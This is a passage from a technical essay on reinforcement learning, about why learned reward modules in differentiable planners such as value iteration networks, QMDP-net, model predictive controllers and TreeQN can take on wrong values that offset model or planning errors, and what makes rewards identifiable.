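In a single choice with $\gamma = 0.9$, action $a$ has reward 0 and leads to a state with value 10, while $b$ has reward 3 and leads to a state with value 5. If a second model swaps the destinations, the formula gives the rewards that keep the action values at 9 and 7.5, which are 4.5 for $a$ and −1.5 for $b$.

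| | True model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $a$ | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Value of $b$ | 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 | −1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.5 |
| Value of $b$ after setting its reward to zero | 4.5 | 9 |

Both models choose $b$ with a probability of 18% under a softmax with temperature 1. The real task gives a reward of 3 for $b$, but someone reading the swapped module would conclude that $b$ is penalized. Setting the reward for $b$ to zero should make the action rarer, and in the true model its probability falls to 1%. In the swapped model, the same edit removes a penalty, and the probability rises to 50%.

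Subtracting 3 instead of writing a zero would give 4.5 in both models, so additive edits still work on the current choice. They fail when applied one step later, although they were safe everywhere when the models differed only by shaping. Suppose an editor adds enough reward in the poorer destination to raise its worth from 5 to 20. In the true model, $b$ is now worth 21 and $a$ is worth 9, so the agent goes to that destination. In the swapped model, $a$ is worth 22.5 and $b$ is worth 7.5, so the agent picks $a$ and arrives in the other state.

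An exchange between reward and transitions can occur even when the transition model is less inaccurate than this one. The wall penalties in value iteration networks are a constrained example.

### Value equivalence

Some researchers regard this freedom as an advantage. A model that has to predict everything about the next state uses capacity on details that don't affect any decision. In 2020 Grimm and colleagues proposed judging models only by what planning requires, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) developed the theory further.

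For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ of the state, the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ applies one Bellman update to $v$, with $\pi$ choosing the action instead of the maximum. A model with its own rewards and transitions has its own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

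The swapped model meets this condition for every policy as long as $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the function in the example. It fails if $\mathcal{V}$ also includes a function that values the two destinations at 10 and 6, because $b$ would then be worth 3 + 5.4 = 8.4 in the true model but still 7.5 in the swapped one.

The class of equivalent models shrinks as the model has to match more functions. To match two functions $v$ and $w$, the same $r'$ must satisfy the exchange formula for both, which requires $(P - P')(v - w) = 0$. Each additional function removes one more direction in which the transitions can be wrong. With $n$ states, matching $n$ sufficiently different functions forces the transitions, and therefore the rewards, to be the true ones. Together, the policies must also take every action, since an action that no policy takes doesn't affect the updates. Grimm and colleagues showed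 in 2020 that if the model must match all functions, the class contains only the environment, or nothing if the network can't represent the environment.

An agent in training rarely has to match arbitrary functions, however. Grimm and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition, proper value equivalence, which requires only that each policy have the same value function in the model as in the environment. This class generally keeps more than one model even when it covers all policies. They proved that an optimal policy for any of those models is also optimal in the environment, and that covering the deterministic policies is enough. They also showed, under mild assumptions, that minimizing MuZero's loss reduces an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. (MuZero also trains on observed rewards, and how accurate its reward predictions are is a question for measurement.)

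The guarantee covers planning in the task as it stands, and it can hold even when the reward is wrong. Suppose no choices remain after the first move in the example, so the two destinations are worth 10 and 5 under every policy. The swapped model then gives every policy the correct value, which makes it properly value equivalent for all policies. Its optimal plan is also optimal in reality, yet it still shows a penalty of 1.5 where the task gives a reward of 3. Proper value equivalence is therefore a poor standard for a planner whose goal people intend to edit, though it is a good one for a planner with a single task.

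### A planner and rewards fitted together

Shah and colleagues also tested joint training directly in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They fitted the rewards together with the value iteration network that represents the person's planning, because people may plan in systematically irrational ways.

The twelve simulated demonstrators were an optimal planner, five biased planners, and noisy versions of all six. Two of the biased planners were inconsistent about time in different ways, one was short-sighted, and the other two were either too confident or not confident enough that their moves would succeed. The demonstrators acted in random 14 × 14 grid worlds with seven rewarded or penalized squares. For each demonstrator, the network received 8,000 policies and the layout of each world. Gradient descent adjusted the planner's weights and the rewards of every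 world to reproduce the behavior.

To test whether the inferred rewards transferred, the researchers gave them to an exact planner and measured how much true reward its plans earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over the demonstrators, the plans earned 2.6% when the rewards and the network had been trained together from random starting weights. In the other version, the researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner on 7,000 simulated examples, used it to infer initial rewards, and then trained both together. Plans made with those rewards earned 86.4%.

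The results table gives the same score, 2.6%, for all twelve demonstrators, which is odd for rewards fitted to such different behavior. But the failure also appeared when the researchers alternated between updating the planner and updating the rewards, again without the optimal start. Those scores varied from one demonstrator to another and averaged −3.9%.

The researchers also checked how well each planner and its rewards predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. For the optimal demonstrator, the two measures ranked the methods in opposite orders:

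| Method | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, rewards inferred | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Joint training, optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Joint training, random start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Many squares have several equally good moves, which limits the accuracy any method can reach, so the 25.7% is less bad than it looks. Even so, anyone choosing a system by its accuracy on behavior would have chosen the one with the useless rewards. This was also true in worlds the network had not trained on, so ordinary validation on new mazes wouldn't have caught the problem.

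Keeping the planner fixed isn't a general solution either. The exact planner's rewards earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator acted optimally but with noise. Their average across demonstrators was 71.9%, lower than that of joint training with the optimal start. A flexible planner helps when the demonstrator departs from the assumed kind of rationality, provided something keeps the planner near a sensible interpretation. In this experiment the starting point did that, but the loss had no term penalizing movement away from optimal planning, so the good result depended on gradient descent staying nearby.

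Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave the underlying argument in 2018. They model the demonstrator as a planning algorithm $D$ that turns a reward function $r$ into a policy $\pi = D(r)$. For any other reward function $r'$, we can define a planner $D'$ that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Then $D'(r') = \pi$, so the pair $(D', r')$ fits the behavior perfectly. If the planner can be anything, even unlimited data can't rule out any reward function.

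Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator uses the same algorithm across similar worlds. This arguably makes a planner that ignores its input implausible, but it can't distinguish an agent that maximizes $r$ from one that minimizes $-r$, because the two behave identically in every world. Optimizing the wrong reward would bring about the worst outcomes available. A value iteration network can easily represent this pair, which is the reversal of map and kernel with $c = 1$.

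### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Reward and transitions can also substitute for each other in experiments. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a reward function and a dynamics model to the same demonstrations. They explain that a truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics both raise the value of the expert's actions, so nobody can tell them apart without some constraint.

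They illustrate this on a 5 × 5 grid where an expert walks from the lower left to the upper right corner. A weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the fitted dynamics must also predict the moves in the data. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the model contained many diagonal moves, which the grid doesn't allow, and these tended to point towards the goal. A comparison method that fitted the dynamics first and then froze them also produced many illegal moves, but these pointed in random directions. This difference is good evidence that joint training caused the optimism, since scarce data alone would explain the illegal moves but not why they pointed towards the goal.

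A larger $\lambda$ reduced the illegal moves and concentrated the learned reward. The paper expresses each cell's reward as a share of the total, and the true reward is entirely in the goal corner. The corner's share of the learned reward was 0.21 at the weakest setting and 0.41 at the strongest, where nearly all the rest was in cells close to the goal. So the reward remained spread out even when the dynamics were much more accurate. Shaping and limited training could each explain some of that spread.

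An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016), had a more encouraging result. Its simulated agent crossed terrain taken from satellite images, where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. Estimating rewards and transitions jointly recovered the transitions more accurately than counting the observed moves, and reproduced the expert's policy better than two methods that estimated the dynamics separately. It also did better when the researchers applied the learned rewards and transitions to another image.

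This doesn't contradict the impossibility arguments, because the setup ruled out most of the possible rewards and transitions in advance. The reward had only two unknown weights, one for image brightness and one for the goal, instead of a separate reward for each state. All forest cells shared the same transition probabilities, as did all open cells. The loss covered observed transitions as well as actions, and the researchers assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics. Under these conditions, the expert's choices provide useful information about places where the data contain few moves. The paper doesn't prove that the solution is unique. A reward module with thousands of weights has none of these restrictions by default.

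### What restores identifiability

If the transitions and discount factor are known, the only remaining ambiguity in the reward is shaping. Economists often remove this ambiguity by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, in every state, which supplies the one missing number per state. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is far from harmless. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the behavior perfectly but has the wrong rewards, and its predictions for a changed environment can be wrong.

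A stronger remedy is to observe behavior under the same reward in different conditions. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, the true and shaped rewards both make "down" better than "up" by 0.81 at $s_1$. If the discount factor changes to 0.5, this gap shrinks to 0.25 under the true reward, because the goal is three moves away, but stays at 0.81 under the shaped reward. An agent that chooses by softmax would show the difference in its action probabilities.

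Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents share a reward function but have sufficiently different discount factors or transitions, at most one reward function, up to an added constant, is consistent with both policies. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails only if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new function. Each state-action pair adds an equation that the two potentials must satisfy, so such a match is unlikely when there are many actions. Cao and colleagues caution that the equations can still be nearly degenerate, in which case small errors in the estimated policies produce large errors in the reward.

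Transfer may not require fully identifying the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies experts who share a reward under different dynamics. According to Rawat and Rust, it proves that linearly independent transition matrices across the environments guarantee transfer even if the reward is not fully identifiable. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for an experimenter who can choose the environments. The number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states, but this excludes ambiguities that remain in every environment, such as the reward's scale, which the paper treats as superficial.

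Observed rewards restrict the exchange between reward and transitions. If training forces $r' = r$ on the transitions in the data, the exchange formula reduces to $(P - P')v = 0$, so the model may still predict the wrong next state, but only one with the same expected value. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single goal, where the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the goal. The agent can't learn from those values which of two equally distant cells a move leads to. The reward module would be correct wherever the data reach, but editing the reward could still fail, because a new reward placed beside one of the two cells might send the agent to the other.

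Letcher and colleagues close this gap by varying the goal. They prove that action values for enough known reward functions determine the transitions uniquely. One generic reward function suffices in a finite deterministic environment, while a stochastic environment needs about as many as it has states, though fewer can be enough in practice. Their method recovered the dynamics of a small four-room maze almost perfectly from 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) similarly fits a user's beliefs about the dynamics on tasks with known rewards, then uses those beliefs to infer rewards on new tasks.

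Action values contain more information than actions do. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) shows that optimal actions alone don't determine the transitions, even if an observer has those actions for every possible table of rewards $r(s,a)$. Around any model with $n$ states in which every transition has nonzero probability, there is an $n(n-1)$-dimensional family of other models with the same optimal actions for every table.

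Batra's formula for the family makes it easy to construct a pair of models. Take two states, X and Y, two actions and a discount factor of 0.8. In the first model, the chance that the next state is X is 75% under one action and 30% under the other when starting from X, and 40% and 13% when starting from Y. In the second model, the chances are 75% and 25% from X, and 50% and 20% from Y. For every reward table of this kind, the best action in each state is the same in both models.

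This result is partly reassuring for the editing test. A planner whose transition model belongs to the true model's family will respond correctly to any replacement of its whole table of state-action rewards, even when its predictions are wrong. This guarantee does not extend to rewards that also depend on the next state. Batra proves that the optimal actions for all rewards of the form $r(s,a,s')$ determine the transitions from every state with at least two actions. Editing such rewards can therefore expose errors that no table of state-action rewards would reveal.

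These theorems assume that the planner computes exact solutions and that the rule for turning values into actions is known. A value iteration network trained on 5,000 maps uses the same reward module for all of them. The maps would identify the reward if the network had the right transitions for each one, but it learns its transitions from the same loss as its reward, and its single transition kernel doesn't account for walls. CALVIN trains its transitions with separate losses, which brings it closer to the theorems' conditions, but its reward map still isn't trained to match observed rewards.

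## When does a wrong reward make a limited planner act better?

An agent at a fork can go left for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or right for no reward. From the cell on the right, it can go forward for a reward of 10, which also ends the episode, or back to the fork for no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 9 and going left is worth 1. But a planner that looks only one step ahead compares the immediate rewards, 1 and 0, and goes left. If its reward module wrongly outputs 5 instead of 0 for going right, the planner goes right and then forward, which is optimal.

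In this example, the true reward leads to worse behavior than the false one, so gradient descent moves the module away from it. If a softmax picks the action, an expert's move to the right has a probability of 27% under the true reward and 98% under the false one. This differs from the non-identifiability in the previous section, where a true and a false reward led to the same behavior and so had the same training loss. The false value is an example of compensation, in which a component takes on wrong values that offset an error or limit elsewhere in the system. The wall penalties in value iteration networks were another example, since they made up for a transition kernel that couldn't represent walls.

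A reward that compensates for one planner's short lookahead can mislead another planner. With the false 5, a planner with unlimited lookahead would go right, return to the fork and go right again forever, because this loop is worth about 26 and collecting the 10 is worth only 14. A bonus between 1 and about 2.1 would have worked for both planners, and so would potential-based shaping, which subtracts the bonus when the agent returns. But the one-step planner's loss doesn't penalize larger bonuses, and with a softmax it keeps falling as the bonus grows.

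### Choosing a reward by its results

Researchers were choosing false rewards deliberately before anyone trained value iteration networks. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the reward as something to optimize. They take a given agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution of environments and a fitness function $F$ that scores the agent's whole history $h$. The optimal reward is the candidate that leads to the highest expected fitness:

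$$r^* = \arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\ \big|\ \text{the agent uses } r\big]$$

This definition doesn't require $r^*$ to resemble $F$. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness counted only the steps on which it was not hungry, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 rewards that Singh and colleagues tried, every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, because larger ones kept the animal from eating often enough. The animal learned by trial and error and did not plan, so the penalty presumably helped it learn faster within its limited lifetime.

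*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) applied the idea to planners. The agent hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors, and each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. The true reward was 1 per worm. The agent learned the transitions from experience and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. When the worm was beyond that horizon, all actions looked equally good and the agent moved at random. The researchers added a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently in its current cell, then searched for the best weights on the bonus and the true reward at each planning depth.

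The bonus made the agent explore systematically, and at some depths it helped at least as much as two more steps of lookahead. It made no difference at depth 0, where the agent doesn't plan, or at depth 8 and above, where every worm was within reach and the true reward was already optimal. Sorg and colleagues concluded that designers should often give limited agents a reward that differs from the designers' own goals, and that how it should differ depends on the agent's limits.

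In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis next used gradient ascent to find such rewards. They differentiated through the planning computation to learn how each reward parameter affected the agent's choices, and adjusted the parameters to increase the true reward the agent collected. Value iteration networks later propagated gradients from actions back to rewards in the same way, but in this earlier method only the reward was trainable.

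### Bonuses in place of search

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) scaled the method up to Atari games. Tree search simulates many possible continuations of a game and averages their rewards to score each move. The planner simulated 100 continuations, each 100 frames long (less than two seconds of play). A convolutional network took the last four screens as input and produced a bonus for each action, which the planner added to the change in the game's score. Training adjusted only this network.

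The learned bonus significantly improved scores in 18 of 25 games. Computing it took time, so Guo and colleagues also gave the planner with the true reward about the same extra time to search deeper or to simulate more continuations. The bonus still did better in 15 of the 18 games. In Q\*bert, the average score was 2,706 with the true reward, 6,444 with the true reward and deeper search, and 47,599 with the bonus. In Asterix, deeper search scored higher than the bonus, 99,728 to 60,353.

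The bonus mostly supplied information about events beyond the end of the search. It wasn't correcting a faulty model, because these planners simulated the games with the emulator itself. For example, when the Q\*bert character steps off the pyramid, the score stays the same throughout the long fall, and the life is lost only at the end. The network gave the fatal move a negative bonus and the other moves positive ones. These bonuses are reasonable forecasts of what happens later, though they don't match the game's scoring rules.

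Forecasts of this kind could instead come from a value function applied where the search stops. At the fork, a one-step planner using the true rewards chooses correctly if the cell on the right has a value of 10. MuZero and TreeQN both use values this way. But *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) showed that, for many agents, some reward function can reproduce the effect of any such value function, but not the reverse. This extra flexibility improved performance when the agents made other approximations besides a short search. A value function at the end of the search therefore reduces the need for the reward to compensate for a short search, but not for the other approximations.

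### A planner that gives no credit for information

Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *QMDP-Net*, found compensation in a fully trained differentiable planner. Their network controls a robot that has a map but doesn't know where on it the robot is. It chooses a move in three steps:

1. **Filter.** The network keeps a belief $b(s)$, the probability that the robot is in each state $s$. It updates the belief after every move and sensor reading, using learned models of both.
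2. **Plan.** It runs value iteration with a learned reward $R(s,a)$ and learned transitions, as if the robot knew its state. This gives a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state.
3. **Average.** It scores each action by its average value over the belief, $q(a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$, and a final layer turns the scores into a choice.

The last two steps are an existing approximation called QMDP. It is fast, but it assumes the robot will know its state from the next step onwards, so it assigns no value to moves that only gain information. Karkus and colleagues compared their network with QMDP run on the true rewards, transitions and sensor model. The last task, Hallway2, is a standard test designed to expose QMDP's weakness.

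| Task | QMDP with the true model | QMDP-net |
|---|---|---|
| 18 × 18 grid with scattered obstacles, noisy | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 19 × 19 maze, noisy | 63.1% | 93.9% |
| 29 × 29 maze | 63.2% | 98.0% |
| Hallway2 | 37.3% | 82.9% |

Both columns use the same planning algorithm, but QMDP was given the true model, while the network had to learn its own. The network's advantage must therefore come from learning something other than the true model. Karkus and colleagues describe such models as "incorrect" but useful, and compare the effect to reward shaping. The gain was large only where QMDP did badly, as we would expect if the learned model compensates for the planner's limitations.

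This result depended on the training data. The network imitated runs by QMDP itself, but only those that had reached the goal. When the researchers included the failed runs, the network did no better than QMDP. Discarding failures gave the network indirect information about which behavior works, and without it, nothing in the training favored doing better than QMDP.

The success rates don't show which component compensated, since training adjusted the reward, the transitions and the sensor model together. In an experiment in the paper's appendix that isolates the reward, Karkus and colleagues gave QMDP the true transitions and sensor model for the 29 × 29 maze and changed only its action costs by hand. They judged the results by the original reward.

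| Costs used by the planner | Success | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True costs | 63.2% | 1.09 |
| Staying put costs 20 times as much | 65.0% | 1.71 |
| Staying put costs 50 times as much, turning right 10 times | 93.0% | 4.96 |

The false penalties help by keeping the robot from getting stuck. Suppose it is equally likely to be facing north or south. If it faces north, turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth 5. If it faces south, the values are reversed. Staying put is worth 8 either way, because the planner assumes that the robot will know its direction a moment later and can then turn correctly. Each turn is worth 7 on average, so the robot stays where it is, learns nothing new, and makes the same choice again. An extra penalty of more than 1 for staying makes it turn, which gives its sensors a chance to detect something new. Penalizing right turns breaks the tie between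 turning left and turning right.

This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a wrong reward can make a limited planner act better, because only the reward changed. The reward would also mislead anyone reading it. The task treats left and right turns the same, but under the modified costs, three left turns have a lower total cost than one right turn. A planner that handled uncertainty properly wouldn't need this difference and might take the longer way round to avoid the cost of a right turn.

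In plots, the network's learned rewards are negative at obstacles and positive at the goal. Karkus and colleagues call them reasonable, although they don't directly match the task's rewards. But the plots come from the 18 × 18 grid, where QMDP already succeeded in 98.1% of runs, so there was little to compensate for. Plots from the mazes and Hallway2 would be much more informative. Each action's reward map is also hard to interpret alone, because the planner's internal actions had different transition probabilities from the robot's real actions with the same number.

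### The right behavior from the wrong model

Engineers often use model predictive control to run chemical plants and vehicles. At every time step, the controller uses a model to plan a sequence of actions, applies the first one and plans again. It minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards, and the cost of a single step is called the stage cost. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that changing the stage cost in the right way can make a controller with a wrong model act optimally.

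Let $L(s,a)$ be the true stage cost, and let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the lowest achievable total costs from a state and from a state with a given first action. If $\hat s_+$ is the next state that the wrong model predicts, the modified cost is

$$\hat L(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\hat s_+)\,\big|\,s,a\big].$$

The controller also adds $V^*$ of the last predicted state as a terminal cost. For a plan of any length $N$, it then has the correct values and the optimal policy. To see why, add up the costs along a plan. The $V^*$ terms largely cancel between neighboring steps, which leaves

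$$Q^*(s,a_0) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \gamma^k\big[\,Q^*(\hat s_k,a_k) - V^*(\hat s_k)\,\big].$$

Each bracket is zero for the best action in the predicted state and positive for any worse one. The optimal policy therefore minimizes the sum, whichever states the model predicts.

The theorem's one condition is that the expected value of $V^*$ must stay finite at every predicted step when the model follows the optimal policy. In these problems, $V^*$ is infinite wherever the system can't avoid violating a constraint, so the predicted path must avoid those states. Gros and Zanon also consider an infinitely long plan without a terminal cost, which requires $\gamma^N\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(\hat s_N)]$ to shrink to zero as $N$ grows. Roughly, the model must be stable under the optimal policy.

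If the model is exact, $\hat L$ equals the true cost $L$. Otherwise, $\hat L$ differs from $L$ by the amount given by the previous section's exchange between reward and transitions. If the model stays wrong, planning with $L$ generally gives worse behavior than planning with $\hat L$, so training for performance favors $\hat L$.

The paper's simplest example shows how different the two costs can be. The state is a single number that the controller should bring to zero, and an action is added to it directly, so the next state is $s + a$ apart from noise. The stage cost is $s^2 + 2a^2$ and there is no discounting. Leaving out a constant for the noise, the best policy is $a = -s/2$, and $V^*(s) = 2s^2$. Now suppose the model wrongly predicts that the state doubles before the action takes effect, so that the next state is $2s + a$. Starting at $s = 1$ and doing nothing has these costs:

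- The true stage cost is 1.
- The real next state is 1, which has a future cost of 2, so $Q^* = 3$.
- The model predicts a next state of 2, which has a future cost of 8.
- The modified stage cost is 3 − 8 = −5.

A person reading this number would conclude that the controller is rewarded for being away from zero, when its purpose is to reach zero. Someone who wanted to double the penalty for being off target might change −5 to −10 and increase the reward for deviation instead.

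In this example, the model's predictions grow by half at every step under the optimal policy, so the controller needs the terminal cost to act correctly. With a less extreme model that multiplies the state by 1.4 instead of 2, the predictions shrink by a tenth at every step under the optimal policy, but the modified cost of doing nothing at $s = 1$ is still negative, at −0.92.

Sorg and colleagues proved a similar theorem in the gradient ascent paper. For any transition model and any desired scores for the actions, they constructed a reward that makes an unlimited planner output those scores. If the scores are the true optimal values, the formula is the same as Gros and Zanon's, with rewards in place of costs. They tested it by giving the worm-hunting agent a fixed model without the walls between the corridors. Planners of depth 0, 2 and 6 all eventually learned rewards that led to optimal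 behavior, but this took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The agent that ignored the model learned fastest, since its reward didn't have to compensate for bad plans.

These constructions need a very flexible reward. That agent had a separate reward value for every pair of observation and action, and Gros and Zanon say that in most realistic cases, no setting of a controller's parameters produces $\hat L$ exactly. They therefore use reinforcement learning to adjust the cost, constraints and model together, which spreads the compensation over several components. In a simulated system with two state variables, the controller learned to avoid heavily penalized constraint violations, but its model didn't converge to the real dynamics. In *Practical Reinforcement Learning of Stabilizing Economic MPC*, Zanon, Gros and Bemporad (2019) say that such training isn't guaranteed to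 produce a physically meaningful model and doesn't need to. They give an example in which halving all the numbers in a linear model and quadrupling the terminal cost leaves every action value unchanged.

Their controller for a simulated evaporation plant reduced operating costs by about 12% compared with one tuned on the nominal model. Both studies also required the learned stage cost to have the bowl shape that stability proofs rely on, although the plant's economic cost doesn't have it. An added term on the initial state compensates for the difference, as in potential-based shaping. Engineers who value stability may well prefer the learned cost, even though it doesn't measure what the plant costs to run.

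### Would better planners remove the pressure?

If false rewards make up for a planner's limits, then deeper search and more accurate models should make them unnecessary. The evidence supports this when the limits disappear. The exploration bonus for the worm-hunting agent became useless once the agent could plan eight steps ahead. When Gros and Zanon ran their evaporator simulation with a plant that matched the controller's model exactly, learning left the parameters almost unchanged. The starting cost was already a tuned substitute for the economic one, so this result shows that the pressure to change it had gone, not that it was the true cost. Even with a perfect planner, the true reward and its equivalents give the same loss, so removing the planner's limits doesn't restore a reward that has already moved.

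More planning may not help at all if the agent has other limits. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the agent had unlimited lookahead but could see the worm only when they were in the same cell. The agent's model treated each observation as a complete description of the world, so the agent couldn't predict where the worm would be.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Unlimited planning, true reward | 0.009 |
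| Random moves | 6.0 |
| Unlimited planning, best false reward | 74.5 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

With the true reward, the planner did far worse than random movement. The best false reward weighted taking actions the agent hadn't tried recently almost seven times as heavily as eating. A better memory helped even more, which suggests judging an improved planner by whether it removes the limit that the false reward makes up for.

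In another experiment, the agent's sensors couldn't tell apart two cells in a dark room. With the true reward, the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. With a reward that penalized places where the model had predicted badly, the agent went around the room instead and ate about six times as many worms. The same reward also worked well in a world where a fan blew the agent off course, another effect its model couldn't represent. A compensating reward can therefore carry over to a new environment if the agent has a similar weakness there.

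Upgrading the planner after training is also risky, as the loop at the fork shows. Karkus and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained their network with 90 rounds of value iteration and tested it with more. On a map of an MIT building, success rose from 86.2% to 96.0% with 180 rounds, then fell to 91.4% with 450. If the model is correct, extra rounds should only improve the plan, but the researchers explain that a learned model can be overfitted to the number of rounds used in training. On a larger map of an Intel laboratory, the benefit of looking further outweighed this effect, and success kept rising, from 40.8% to 83.4% and then 94.4%.

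Gros and Zanon warn that fitting a controller's model more closely to data can also be counterproductive when the model can't match the real system. Zanon and colleagues proved that fitting the model separately does no harm if the remaining parameters are flexible enough to represent the optimal values perfectly, but they note that this can fail with the imperfect controllers used in practice. The 2021 work on implicit differentiation proposes training the model for the resulting policy's performance, which avoids the conflict between accuracy and performance. But any error that helps the agent act well can then remain in the model, and a reward trained alongside the model can adapt to those errors.

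## What does TreeQN gain from a loss on its predicted rewards?

When a value iteration network learns from an expert's moves, its loss never compares the reward map with a real reward. In *TreeQN and ATreeC* (2017), Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues added such a comparison, called a grounding loss, to a planner for Atari games. This loss raised the agent's score in the game they tested it on, but they did not report whether it made the predicted rewards accurate.

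### How the tree computes the value of an action

TreeQN modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard agent that encodes the last few screens as a vector and computes a value for each action directly from it. TreeQN keeps the encoder, whose output is the latent state $z$ (512 numbers in the Atari games), and puts a small search tree after it.

To imagine an action, the network applies two layers. The first is the same for every action and can represent changes that happen whatever the agent does. The second has separate weights for each action $a$:

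$$z_{\text{env}} = z + \tanh(W_{\text{env}}\, z + b_{\text{env}}), \qquad z_a = z_{\text{env}} + \tanh(W_a\, z_{\text{env}})$$

The network scales the latent state to length 1 before each such step, so the state's size can't drift. It repeats the step for every action from every new latent state until the tree reaches the chosen depth, which was one or two in the Atari games. At each latent state, a two-layer reward module predicts the immediate reward of every action, and a single linear layer predicts the state's value $V$.

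The network then works back from the ends of the tree to the root. If action $a$ leads from $z$ to $z'$, its value is

$$Q(z,a) = \hat r(z,a) + \gamma \Big[ (1-\lambda)\, V(z') + \lambda\, b\big(Q(z',\cdot)\big) \Big], \qquad b(x) = \sum_i x_i\, \text{softmax}(x)_i.$$

At the last level, the bracket contains only $V(z')$. The setting $\lambda$ balances the direct value estimate against the result of looking further ahead. The function $b$ is a soft maximum, an average that gives larger numbers more weight. Unlike an ordinary maximum, it sends gradients along every branch.

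TreeQN is trained with Q-learning. The target for the chosen action's value is the sum of up to five observed rewards, plus an estimate of the rewards after those, computed by an older copy of the network. Gradients of the squared error pass back through the backup, the reward module, the value layer, the transitions and the encoder. ATreeC uses the same tree but turns its outputs into action probabilities and trains them with an actor-critic method, which uses a separate value estimate to evaluate the actions.

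### Two grounding losses

The Q-learning loss depends only on the total value of an action, not on how TreeQN divides it between the predicted reward and the value of the next state. Suppose a move gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.99. A tree of depth 1 should value the move at 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. The loss is just as low if the reward module outputs 10.9 and the value layer outputs 0. The reward module has the same input as the last layer of a DQN and also produces one number per action, so TreeQN could become an ordinary DQN with its action values labelled "reward".

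Farquhar and colleagues tried two additions to the Q-learning loss $\mathcal{L}_Q$. Reward grounding compares predicted with observed rewards:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Q + \eta_r \sum_t \sum_{l=1}^{d} \big( \hat r_{l|t} - r_{t+l-1} \big)^2$$

Here $\hat r_{l|t}$ is the reward predicted at level $l$ of the tree built at time $t$, on the branch for the actions that the agent went on to take. State grounding compares the latent state predicted on that branch with the encoding of the screen that actually appeared:

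$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Q + \eta_s \sum_t \sum_{l=1}^{d} \big\| z_{l|t} - z_{0|t+l} \big\|^2$$

"TreeQN and ATreeC" describes the loss weights $\eta_r$ and $\eta_s$ as setting where TreeQN falls between model-free learning and conventional planning. With both weights at zero, TreeQN is a model-free agent whose network is structured like a planner. With perfect grounding, it would be a conventional planner with a learned model. The paper hypothesizes that the best setting lies somewhere between the two.

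### What the Seaquest experiment measured

The researchers varied the weights on the reward and state losses in Seaquest, a submarine game. An intermediate weight on the reward loss raised final returns, while the state loss did not help. All later experiments used a weight of 1 for the reward loss and 0 for the state loss.

The TreeQN paper suggests that the reward loss helps because it trains the network to predict part of what it must learn anyway, since the Q-learning target is built from observed rewards. Latent states don't appear in the target, so a loss on them may compete with the main objective. Informal attempts to make the network reconstruct the screen from its latent states also gave poor results.

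In the main comparison, each score is the average over five training runs:

| | Seaquest | Alien | Enduro | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3,465 | 1,969 | 625 | 3,968 |
| DQN with a larger latent state | 3,909 | 2,187 | 682 | 3,493 |
| TreeQN, depth 1 | 9,302 | 2,321 | 800 | 2,254 |
| TreeQN, depth 2 | 8,241 | 2,497 | 825 | 581 |

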